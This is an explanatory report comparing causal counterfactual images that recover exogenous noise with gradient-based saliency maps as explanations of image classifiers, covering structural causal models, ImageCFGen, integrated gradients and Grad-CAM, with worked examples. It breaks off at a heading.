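# Do counterfactual images that recover exogenous noise explain image classifiers more faithfully than saliency maps?

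## Counterfactual images, saliency maps and the meaning of faithfulness

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. It computes the label using millions of learned numbers, and inspecting them reveals very little about why a particular picture got its label. Saliency maps and counterfactual images are two of the best-known kinds of methods that try to explain a single decision, and researchers disagree about which better matches what the classifier does.

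*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) tests its explanation method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Suppose a classifier trained on CelebA labels one face "young". A saliency map is a second picture that scores each pixel or region by its importance to the output. Many methods compute the score from the classifier's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. For this face, the high scores might lie along the hairline. A counterfactual image is an altered photograph, here showing the same person in the same pose and light but with grey hair instead of brown. If the label changes to "not young", hair colour made a difference for this face.

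The saliency map highlights the hairline but doesn't show whether its colour, its shape or the forehead beside it mattered. The altered photograph identifies an attribute, but making it requires deciding which other features of the face should change along with the hair and which should stay the same.

### Structural causal models and exogenous noise

One set of rules for settling that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Structural counterfactuals* (2013) is a short account of the theory. Its core is the structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations with one equation for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own:

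x = f(direct causes of x, noise of x)

The noise is "exogenous" because it comes from outside the model. It represents all the background conditions that shaped a variable but that the model does not explain. The word "noise" can mislead, since it suggests blur or measurement error. The exogenous noise includes the writer's style in a picture of a handwritten digit, and most of what makes the sitter recognisable in a portrait. Once every noise term has a value, the equations determine the values of all the model's other variables.

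The equations also have a direction, from causes to effects. An equation for brightness describes how brightness comes about. Rearranging it to solve for thickness is valid algebra, but the result doesn't describe any process in the world. The causal graph has arrows from each cause to its effects, and a variable's descendants are the variables it affects, directly or through others. An intervention, written do(a), replaces one variable's equation with a constant. The variable then no longer responds to its usual causes, but its descendants still respond to it.

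A small example shows how these parts work together. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, built a test set from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which thicker strokes make a digit brighter. A simplified version of their rule is

brightness = 2 × thickness + noise

One digit has thickness 2 and brightness 7. How bright would it have been with thickness 3? Pearl's procedure takes three steps.

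1. Abduction infers the noise from what was observed. Since 7 = 2 × 2 + noise, this digit's noise is 3.
2. Action carries out do(thickness = 3), replacing whatever equation thickness had with the constant 3.
3. Prediction runs the changed model with the old noise: 2 × 3 + 3 = 9.

The image also has an equation, which in the test set of Pawlowski and colleagues sets the thickness and brightness of a handwritten shape. The shape is the image's own noise, so the counterfactual image has the same shape, with strokes of thickness 3 and brightness 9.

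In this simple rule the noise affects how bright a digit is but has no effect on how much it brightens, because one extra unit of thickness always adds 2. The rule that Pawlowski and colleagues actually used is S-shaped:

brightness = 191 × σ(0.5 × noise + 2 × thickness − 5) + 64

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When thickness rises from 2 to 3, a digit with noise 0 goes from about 115 to about 204. A digit with noise 2 goes from about 160 to about 232, a smaller rise from the same intervention. With equations like this, we can't calculate the effect on a particular digit without first recovering its noise.

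When several noise values fit the observation, abduction gives a distribution instead of a single value. Pearl replaces the prior probabilities of the noise with its probabilities given the evidence, so the answer is also a distribution over possible outcomes. Nobody can write down the equations for photographs, so trained networks have to approximate them, including a generator that turns attributes and noise into an image.

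### Why keeping the noise matters

Two simpler questions resemble the counterfactual one. Suppose that the noise in the simple rule averages zero over the whole collection. Conditioning means looking up the digits that happen to have thickness 3, and their average brightness is 6. Intervening on the population means setting every digit's thickness to 3 and drawing the noise afresh, which again gives an average of 6. The digit in question, by contrast, would have had brightness 9, because it is unusually bright and would have stayed so.

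Conditioning on thickness and intervening on it give the same result here only because nothing besides the causal arrow links thickness to brightness. They give different results when applied to brightness, the effect. Digits with brightness 9 tend to be thick, since thick strokes make a digit brighter, but setting brightness to 9 by intervention leaves every digit's thickness unchanged. Pearl illustrates the same difference with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because they know that Kennedy died and reason from that fact. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", because they imagine history with one event changed and no longer assume that Kennedy died.

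The choice among these questions matters when explaining a single classifier decision. Photographs of other people with grey hair would also differ from the "young" face in age, skin, clothing and lighting, any of which might have changed the label. If the noise is held fixed and the causal model is right, the two images differ only in the chosen attribute and its descendants.

Adding the classifier to the end of this chain gives one causal model of attributes, noise, image and label, with the classifier as its last equation. Bjøru and colleagues stress that the classifier's prediction must be distinguished from the attribute it predicts. A person's age is a cause of the pixels, and the pixels are the cause of the label "young", but altering the pixels does not change the person's age. To explain a decision, one changes an attribute, generates the new image, runs the classifier on it and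 compares the output with the original. Bjøru and colleagues turn such comparisons into a score called the probability of sufficiency. For a case where the attribute has one value and the classifier returns one label, it is the probability that setting the attribute to another value would produce the other label.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual explanation"

Much of the literature on explaining AI systems uses the term "counterfactual explanation" for something that needs no SCM. The usage goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who wanted to give people usable reasons for automated decisions. Their model case is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The explanation is the smallest change to the input that produces a different output. To find it,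 they search for a new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ the desired output, and d a measure of distance from the original input x. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the search raises the weight λ until x′ comes close enough to it.

The result depends heavily on the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and score on the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. They then asked what changes would bring one student's slightly above-average prediction down to the average. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two permitted values, the grade-point average fell from 3.1 to 1.5 and the LSAT score barely changed. For the same network and student, with a distance that adjusts for how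 much each variable normally varies and favours changing few of them, the grade-point average stayed at 3.1 and the LSAT score fell from 39 to 34.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they use no causal model and treat the variables as independent of one another. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public, and that someone checking a decision for errors in the data may not need one. They are more cautious about images, and want more research before anyone relies on counterfactual explanations for them. The smallest change that flips an image classifier's output is often an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern of pixel changes that people can hardly see. The altered input is very close to the original but lies slightly outside the space of real images.

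Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, a review of the field, call this concept "quite distinct" from the causal one, and Bjøru and colleagues avoid the clash by calling such explanations "contrastive". In what follows, a causal counterfactual is the image that an SCM gives when the noise stays and an attribute changes, and a minimal-change counterfactual is the smallest edit that changes the output. (The "abductive explanations" of formal, logic-based work are something else again, defined in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) as minimal sets of input values that fix the prediction whatever the other inputs are.)

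The digit shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a classifier returns "bright" when brightness exceeds 8 and "dim" otherwise, ignoring thickness. It labels the digit, which has brightness 7, "dim". The minimal-change counterfactual raises brightness to just over 8 and leaves the strokes alone. The causal counterfactual under do(thickness = 3) has brightness 9, so the label flips to "bright". This correctly shows that thicker strokes would have changed the digit's label, but a reader who took it to show which features the classifier uses would wrongly conclude that thickness is one of them. The minimal change avoids that error, but on its own it doesn't show that thicker strokes can change the label.

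### Faithfulness, plausibility and truth

This report compares the two kinds of explanation by their faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote about language software, but the distinction also applies to image classifiers, where an explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the classifier's output depends on, whether or not it looks sensible to people.

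Jacovi and Goldberg invent a case to show how easily a convincing explanation can be mistaken for a faithful one. A system highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. When the answer is correct it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong it highlights random punctuation marks. People who use the system do better at their task because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, yet none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that user performance, human ratings and comparison with answers that people have marked as correct cannot establish faithfulness. For example, if a tumour classifier responds to a scanner artefact in the corner of the image, a faithful saliency map has its high scores in that corner, and a map that neatly outlines the tumour is wrong. Counterfactual images carry a similar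 risk, since a generator can paint convincing wrinkles even if the classifier ignores them.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) also points out that an explanation can be objectively correct but unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion for different reasons. This difference is greatest when the model is wrong. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier labels "no tumour" although it contains one. A radiologist's correct account of the scan would not explain that output. To audit the classifier, Kelly and colleagues look for a small change to the scan that changes the output to "tumour", even if the change doesn't look like any disease, because an auditor needs to find where the classifier departs from medicine.

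Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so for some inputs it will depart from what the model does, and Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This is hard to measure, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with verdicts that can vary across tasks and models. Anyone with access to an image classifier can at least change the picture and run the classifier again, though the dispute is largely over which changes count as a fair test.

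Defenders of causal counterfactuals argue that images with recovered noise explain a classifier more faithfully because they show how its output for a particular image responds when an attribute changes along with everything it affects. Defenders of saliency maps consider scores computed from the classifier's own gradient more faithful because these scores require neither a causal graph nor a generator. Kelly and colleagues take a third position. They treat the classifier itself as the causal model, with pixels as causes and the label as effect, and test it by changing the pixels directly. They argue that using a generator only explains one black box with another.

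## The case for recovering the image's noise

One way to test whether a face classifier responds to skin colour is to compare its outputs on light-skinned and dark-skinned faces, either photographed or generated. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) object that these faces may also differ in other ways. They propose regenerating a single face with the same noise but a different skin colour, so that a change in the classifier's label can be attributed to skin colour and its effects.

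Those who favour recovering the noise think saliency maps give less useful explanations. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, point out that a saliency method ranks pixels, whereas a person describes a face by its age, hair colour, make-up or beard. They want to know how a classifier that labelled a beardless woman "woman" would have labelled her if she had a beard. They also distrust minimal-change counterfactuals. The search for one starts from a different output and then looks at what changed in the image, so some of the changes may merely accompany the one that affected the output.

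The argument works only if the unexplained part of the image is independent of the attributes, an assumption that Bjøru and colleagues make explicit. If making a person older would also have altered something in that part, holding it fixed produces the wrong counterfactual image. In their demonstration, they took two faces that a CelebA classifier had labelled young. Adding glasses changed neither label, while making the hair grey changed the man's label to old. However, they gave the generator the whole original photograph, including the original hair colour, instead of inferring the noise.

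### Each image as its own control

In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) compare the approach to a within-subjects experiment, in which every participant goes through every condition. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 test X-rays, 100 of them from women, and wants a classifier's average output for women. The ordinary estimate averages 100 outputs and has variance σ²/100, where σ² is the variance of the output among women. Ibrahim and colleagues would instead regenerate all 1,000 X-rays as women's. If the causal model is correct, the variance is then at most (σ² + s²)/1000, where s² is the variance added by the generator's randomness, and the gain over the ordinary estimate is greater for rarer groups.

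That result is weaker support for keeping the noise than it appears, because a correct generator could also produce images of 1,000 new women and average over them. Keeping the noise helps more when we subtract the output for a patient's original X-ray from the output for the altered one, because the patient's individual features affect both outputs and their effects tend to cancel.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew which classifiers were biased. They trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. To bias some of them, they discarded each training X-ray of a man with the disease or a woman without it with probability 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95, so that being female was correlated with having the disease. They then generated 16 versions of each test X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages, with the patient's noise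 held fixed.

The ordinary test loss, a measure of prediction error, was almost the same for the unbiased classifier (0.444) and the most biased one (0.443). The average loss over the 16 counterfactual versions rose from 0.594 to 0.699 at the middle level of bias and then stayed there, so it separated biased from unbiased classifiers better than it ranked the biased ones. Ibrahim and colleagues made nine comparisons between a classifier and a more biased one, including classifiers with a bias towards older patients. On average over repeated runs, the counterfactual loss rose in 8.66 of the nine, against 6.33 for the ordinary loss. This is good evidence that images with recovered noise can expose a real dependence. Ibrahim and colleagues add that their measures are only as good as the generator's realism and causal validity.

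### How a network infers the noise

For the digits, abduction is a matter of algebra. Even the S-shaped brightness rule has an exact inverse:

noise = 2 × [logit((brightness − 64) / 191) − 2 × thickness + 5]

Here logit is the inverse of the logistic function. A digit with thickness 2 and brightness 159.5 can only have noise 2. For a photograph, no equation is known, so a network has to learn both the equation and a way to invert it.

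Pawlowski and colleagues use the term "deep SCM" for an SCM whose equations are neural networks. They assume that each noise term affects only its own variable and that the noise terms are independent. This lets them infer each noise term separately, from its variable's value and the values of that variable's direct causes. They also assume that every variable is observed and that no hidden cause affects two of them. They describe three kinds of network that can be used for this.

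**Normalising flows.** A flow is a chain of reversible steps that turns a draw from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into a realistic value of the variable. If x = f(ε; a), where ε is the noise and a stands for the direct causes, then abduction is simply ε = f⁻¹(x; a), and it is exact. Training maximises the probability that the flow gives to the data,

p(x | a) = p(ε) / |det ∇f(ε; a)|

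where the determinant measures how much f stretches the space around ε. The drawback is that every step must handle as many numbers as the data contain, which becomes expensive for images. Pawlowski and colleagues therefore used flows for single numbers such as thickness, brightness and age.

**Variational encoders.** For the image itself they used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and expand it again. They split the image's noise into two parts. The code z has only 16 numbers for a digit and carries its overall shape and style. The other part, u, has one number per pixel and carries whatever the code misses. The expanding network, or decoder, computes an average value μ for each pixel from the code and the attributes, and the image is

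x = μ(z, a) + σ × u

where σ sets the size of the pixel-level departures. The compressing network, or encoder, takes the image and its attributes and returns a distribution Q over codes that might have produced it. Nobody can compute the exact probability of an image under this model, so training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

E[log p(x | z, a)] − KL(Q(z | x, a) ‖ P(z))

The first term is high when codes drawn from Q reproduce the image well. The second is a penalty that grows as Q departs from P, the distribution of codes before anyone has seen the image. To recover the noise, one draws a code from Q and solves the image equation for u. The code is an approximation, but u is exact given the code. Repeating the draw gives a spread of possible counterfactuals.

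An adversarial encoder estimates the noise behind real images. It is trained with a generator, which makes images from noise and attributes, and a discriminator, which receives either a real image with its attributes and estimated noise or a generated image with the attributes and noise that produced it. Training adjusts the encoder and generator until the discriminator can no longer tell which combination it received. The encoder then approximately reverses the generator. Pawlowski and colleagues described this design without testing it, and Dash and colleagues built their method on it.

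Later work has kept the framework and improved the image networks. *Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* (2025) still uses flows for the attributes, and models the image with a hierarchical autoencoder, which has several layers of codes. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) replaces the autoencoder with a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing random speckle step by step. It also infers an additional code meant to preserve identity and background.

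### Why pixel detail survives

Autoencoders are known for blurry pictures, yet the counterfactuals of Pawlowski and colleagues keep fine detail. The reason is a short piece of algebra that applies when σ is a constant, as it was in their experiments. Abduction gives

u = (x − μ(z, a)) / σ

Now change the attributes from a to a′ and put the same z and u back into the image equation:

x′ = μ(z, a′) + σ × u = x + [μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)]

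The counterfactual is the original image plus the difference between two decoder averages. Suppose one pixel of a brain scan is 130, and the decoder's average for it is 120 at the patient's real age and 112 at age 70. The counterfactual pixel is 130 + (112 − 120) = 122. An ordinary conditional generator would output 112 and lose the 10 units of detail that the decoder missed. Both averages contain the decoder's blur, so most of it cancels.

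The formula also implies that preserved detail is weak evidence of an accurate counterfactual. If the attributes don't change, the difference is zero and the formula returns the original image exactly, however poor the decoder. If the decoder's output didn't depend on age, changing the patient's age would return the original scan, still sharp but not aged. If the decoder fails to reproduce some trace of the old attribute, such as a fine wrinkle, that trace becomes part of u and appears unchanged in the new image.

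In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) suggest why the constant-σ design worked. Pawlowski and colleagues had fixed σ at a very small value, which makes the encoder nearly an exact inverse of the decoder. Their model in effect imitated a flow, which may also help explain why images sampled from it at random looked poor. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues replaced it with a hierarchical autoencoder that learns σ for each pixel, and obtained sharp brain scans and chest X-rays of 192 by 192 pixels. But they found that a network can ignore a changed attribute when the noise is held fixed, even though it responds to the same attribute when the noise is newly sampled, so they added another round of training to correct this. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) similarly reports that recovering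 all of the noise in face images kept the face closer to the original but made the requested change less reliable.

Pawlowski and colleagues tested their full procedure on the digits, where the true rule gives the correct counterfactual. They raised each digit's thickness by 2 and measured the average error per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The model with the correct causal graph had an error of 17.6. When they left out the arrow from thickness to brightness, the strokes grew thicker but no brighter, and the error was 31.8. A model with no arrows left the image unchanged and had an error of 41.6. Since all three models recover the image's noise in the same way, these numbers measure the value of the right graph more than that of abduction.

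Pawlowski and colleagues also trained a deep SCM on 13,750 brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. The attributes were age, sex, brain volume and the volume of the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities in the brain. Raising a person's age made the ventricles slightly larger and the brain smaller, while the folds of the cortex, which no attribute describes, stayed in place. This is the desired result, but there is no true counterfactual scan to compare it with. They suggest that a second scan of the same person some years later could serve as an approximate check on the effect of age.

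### From counterfactual images to an explanation

A deep SCM produces images, and explaining a classifier takes a further step. Dash and colleagues supply it with ImageCFGen. The user provides a causal graph of the attributes, and the method estimates the equation behind each arrow from data. To make a counterfactual, an encoder E infers the noise from the image x and its attributes a. The attribute model then sets the chosen attribute to its new value and updates its descendants, keeping each one's own noise, which gives a new set of attributes a′. A generator G turns the old noise and the new attributes into an image:

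x′ = G(E(x, a), a′)

Adversarial encoders often reproduce an image badly, which suggests that they have not recovered its noise well. To improve on this, Dash and colleagues used a StyleGAN-type generator, known for realistic faces. They froze it after training, then tuned the encoder to reduce the error in both the reproduced image and the recovered noise. On CelebA, the mean squared error of the reproduced images fell from 0.177 to 0.103, and the average error in the noise fell from 1.938 to 0.940.

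That is a large improvement, but the reproductions are still imperfect. If the classifier's output on the counterfactual is compared with its output on the real photograph, part of the difference may come from the generator's errors. Dash and colleagues therefore replace the photograph with a reconstruction, G(E(x, a), a), made by passing the inferred noise and the *unchanged* attributes through the generator. The reconstruction has the same noise as the counterfactual and comes from the same generator, so the two differ only in the attributes. However, the explanation then concerns the classifier's output on the reconstruction, and it may not apply to the photograph if the classifier treats the two differently. The constant-σ formula avoids this problem because it returns the photograph itself when the attributes are unchanged.

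ImageCFGen yields two scores. The counterfactual importance score for an attribute that is either present or absent is

importance = y(attribute set to 1) − y(attribute set to 0)

where y is the classifier's output on the corresponding version of one image. Averaging over many images gives the attribute's importance for the classifier as a whole. The bias score uses labels, with 1 for the favourable one:

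bias = p(base 0, counterfactual 1) − p(base 1, counterfactual 0)

It runs from −1, when the change always turns a favourable label into an unfavourable one, to 1, when it always does the reverse.

### The "attractive" classifier

CelebA's annotators labelled each face as attractive or not, and Dash and colleagues trained a classifier to predict that label. They drew 10,000 test images and generated seven counterfactuals for each, varying hair colour, pale skin and a fringe. They left out cases where the face already had the attribute. For comparison, they also mirrored and brightened the images, two edits that need no causal model.

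| Change to the image | Labels that flipped | Share of flips towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Brightening | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
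| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Fringe | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |

Giving a face black hair and pale skin flipped 18% of the labels, and 94% of those flips were towards "attractive". Black hair alone had almost no directional effect, and the same pattern holds for the other hair colours, so pale skin appears to be responsible. Dash and colleagues write that the flips for blond hair with pale skin were mostly away from "attractive", but their figures and formula show that they were mostly towards it. Pale skin also had the highest importance score in favour of "attractive", and baldness had the highest score against it.

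As a control, brightening the whole picture produced as many flips in one direction as in the other, which suggests that pale skin matters for more than making the picture lighter. Neither mirroring nor brightening would have revealed the preference for pale skin, and this is the best evidence in the study for changing a named attribute.

The same row shows a limit of the bias score. Brightening flipped more labels than any change of attribute, so the classifier's output plainly depends on brightness, yet the bias is practically zero because the flips cancel out. The share of labels that flipped is a better measure of what the output depends on. The bias score is meant for judging fairness, and even there Dash and colleagues claim too much for it. They argue that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair, meaning that changing a sensitive attribute would leave its output for every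 individual the same. But the score is also zero when the change harms as many people as it helps.

The causal graph mattered little in this test. Dash and colleagues drew an arrow from each attribute to the image and none between attributes, so changing one attribute left the others unchanged. They left out sex because they thought any graph for it would reflect social conventions. In a separate test, they let youth affect grey hair, glasses and a receding hairline. Making young faces old gave a bias of −0.136, and making old faces young gave 0.087.

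Finally, they retrained the classifier with a penalty for treating a base image and its counterfactual differently. The bias for black hair with pale skin fell from 0.159 (slightly above the earlier 0.158) to 0.032, and for brown hair with pale skin from 0.154 to 0.012. Retraining therefore removed most of the measured bias, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. But the same generator produced the images for both the retraining and the bias measurement, so the result doesn't establish that the classifier now treats real photographs of light-skinned and dark-skinned people alike.

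Dash and colleagues also showed people pairs of a counterfactual and its base image and asked them to pick out the counterfactual. The average score across 66 responses was 5.15 out of 10, about what guessing would give. So the edits look natural, which makes them plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms but does not show whether they are faithful.

### What the validity proof assumes

Dash and colleagues prove that ImageCFGen generates the counterfactual that Pearl's theory defines. The proof assumes that the true SCM belongs to a class in which the causal graph and the data uniquely determine its equations, and that the encoder, generator and attribute model all match those equations.

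Once these are granted, the proof is short. Write the true image equation as x = g(a, ε). Pearl's procedure solves it for the noise, ε = g⁻¹(x, a), and then computes the counterfactual image g(a′, ε). If G equals g and E equals g⁻¹, then G(E(x, a), a′) is the same image. The proof confirms that the method has the right structure, but it gives no reason to think that a particular trained network has learned the right equations. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that two SCMs can match on all observations and interventions and still produce different counterfactuals.

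The method "relies on accurate knowledge of the causal graph", and its generator may fail in unknown ways. The paper describes the method as an early prototype that is not suitable for deployment.

### A causal graph without abduction

Parafita and Vitrià agreed in 2019 that explanations should respect a causal graph, but they left out the abduction step. In their model, a network computes the probabilities of an attribute's values from its causes, and a random number then selects one. They argued that there is no good reason to preserve this number, because it is only a device for sampling and describes nothing about what the image shows.

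Suppose, for example, that an attribute has three categories with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a random number between 0 and 1 selects the category: below 0.5 gives the first, from 0.5 to 0.8 the second, and above 0.8 the third. We observe the first category, so the number was below 0.5. An intervention then changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If we keep the same number, the result is the first category if the number was below 0.2 and the second otherwise. It can never be the third, although that is now the most likely category overall. If we had ordered the intervals first, third, second, the result could have been the third category but never the second. Both orderings give the same probabilities before and after the intervention, so we could not determine from any data which is right.

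Parafita and Vitrià therefore keep the attributes that the intervention doesn't affect and draw new values for its descendants. They repeat the draw many times and average the classifier's outputs. This avoids an arbitrary sampling rule but makes the comparison less fair. In the earlier example, thickening an unusually bright digit while keeping its noise raised its brightness from 7 to 9. With fresh noise the average is 6, so the typical "counterfactual" digit has thicker strokes but is dimmer than the original, because the change combines the effect of the intervention with the loss of the digit's unusual brightness.

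The disagreement concerns only the noise of the attributes. For the image, Parafita and Vitrià wanted a generator that starts from the original picture and preserves everything the causal graph leaves out, much as a deep SCM does. They tried existing face editors and found that quality fell as more attributes changed at once. Editors trained to produce only realistic faces also struggled with rare combinations that an intervention may well require, such as a woman with a moustache.

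They lacked a suitable generator, so they tested their method on 3D Shapes, 480,000 synthetic pictures of simple objects in a coloured room. The dataset contains every combination of its six factors, so they could look up each counterfactual picture. They invented a causal structure in which an object's "type" affected the floor colour. They then discarded pictures outside a certain range of brightness, which made wall colour correlate with type although neither caused the other. For one misclassified picture, they tried every value of every factor, with 100 draws each. Only changing the floor colour corrected the error, so the method did not attribute the error to the misleading wall colour, at least for this picture. But looking up a picture requires no recovered noise, so the test doesn't show whether explanations of real photographs are worse without it.

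A year later, the same two researchers adopted abduction in *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2020). They used flows to model a synthetic table of employees and explained a network that predicted the employees' salaries. For one woman, the network predicted $31,548. They recovered her noise, set her gender to male, and updated the attributes that gender affects, which raised the prediction to $37,586, a difference of $6,038. Setting everyone's gender and drawing fresh noise gave an average difference of about $4,400, which is also correct for this predictor but describes the population rather than her.

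Their earlier objection still applies to part of this method. For categorical attributes, they draw random numbers and keep those that reproduce the observed category, so the answer still depends on the sampling rule. For continuous attributes, *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) cites a result that the data can determine the counterfactual when there are no hidden common causes and each variable moves in only one direction as its noise increases.

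## The case for gradient saliency and the tests it has faced

Computing a gradient requires only the classifier and an image, whereas causal counterfactuals explain the classifier using other trained networks, which may fail in unknown ways.

The plain gradient gives pixel i the score

saliency of pixel i = ∂S/∂x_i

where S is the classifier's output for one label, such as "young", and x_i is the pixel's value. A score of 0.3 means that raising the pixel by a tiny amount h raises the output by about 0.3 × h, and the approximation improves as h shrinks. This follows from the definition of a derivative, so it holds whether or not anyone knows how faces age. For a classifier that only adds up weighted pixels, the gradient is the list of weights, and it predicts the effect of changes of any size.

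Chang, Creager and colleagues, in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, call the gradient "a sort of instantaneous counterfactual", because it shows how the output would change if pixels changed by a vanishingly small amount. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that if the changes are small enough, the gradient separates without error the pixels that matter to the output from those that don't. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that gradients are also useful for quick inspection and debugging, because producing a map takes only a few backward passes, the same calculation that training uses.

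A plain gradient is therefore always accurate for small enough changes to the image, though it can be unhelpful. Most objections concern larger changes and the methods researchers built to handle them.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the problem with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

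The output equals x when x is between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 when x is larger. At x = 2 the gradient is 0 because small changes to x don't affect the output, but reducing x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. This flattening is called saturation. When an image contains more than enough evidence for a label, the classifier's gradient can be close to zero at the pixels that provide that evidence.

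Saturation occurs in real networks too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) dimmed 30 photographs and recorded the activity inside Inception, a widely used image network. In the deepest layer it examined, the pattern of activity barely changed between 60% and full brightness.

Sundararajan and colleagues respond by adding up gradients along a path. They choose a baseline image x′, usually black, and move in a straight line from it to the picture x. The integrated gradient of pixel i is

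IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the classifier's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the path passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. That is the whole of the output that x accounts for. In general the scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations usually approximate the integral well enough.

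A plain gradient estimates the effect of a small change to a pixel, whereas integrated gradients give the pixel a share of the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. There can be more than one reasonable way to divide that difference. Suppose F = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give x₁ the entire output of 1, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the path. Another method, taken from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs on one at a time, averages their effects over every possible order, and gives each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

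They nevertheless argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four corrected versions. Such proofs show which method follows from a set of requirements, but not whether those requirements are the ones that someone explaining a classifier needs.

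### What the baseline assumes

The baseline represents the absence of what the picture shows. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend black for object recognition because the classifier's output for a black image is near zero and the image contains no objects. They add that an image of random noise has the same property.

The choice of baseline can set a pixel's score to zero regardless of how the classifier uses that pixel. This happens when the pixel has the same value in the picture and the baseline, so that x_i − x′_i = 0. Suppose a classifier labels a face "young" because the hair is black. With a black baseline, the pure black pixels in the hair score zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the zero baseline "often pathological" and adds that the early part of the path runs through inputs unlike the training data, where training didn't constrain the gradients.

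*FRInGe* (2026) reviews attempts to make the choice of baseline less arbitrary and reports that different baselines can produce qualitatively different maps. One remedy is to average the scores over many baselines drawn from the data. For medical scans, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) examines using a counterfactual image as the baseline, which is a version of the scan for which the classifier's prediction is neutral. If that image differs from the original only in the pixels responsible for the prediction, all of the score falls on those pixels. But making the image is likely to require the kind of generator that gradient methods were supposed to avoid.

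### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of small grids, or feature maps, each of which records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Let A^k be the k-th grid, with Z cells. Grad-CAM first computes a weight for each grid, the average gradient of the label's score over its cells:

w_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S/∂A^k_ij

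It then adds up the weighted grids and discards negative totals:

map = max(0, Σ w_k A^k)

Suppose in one cell the first pattern has activity 3 and weight 0.5, and the second has activity 1 and weight −0.2. The cell's score is (3 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.2) = 1.3. A high score is supposed to show that the patterns in that part of the picture favour the label.

This gives up the exactness of the plain gradient. A pattern that raises the output in one place and lowers it in another may get a weight near zero. The maps are also coarse. In the hand-sign classifier described in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, too large an area to show the edges of single fingers.

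### Randomising the classifier

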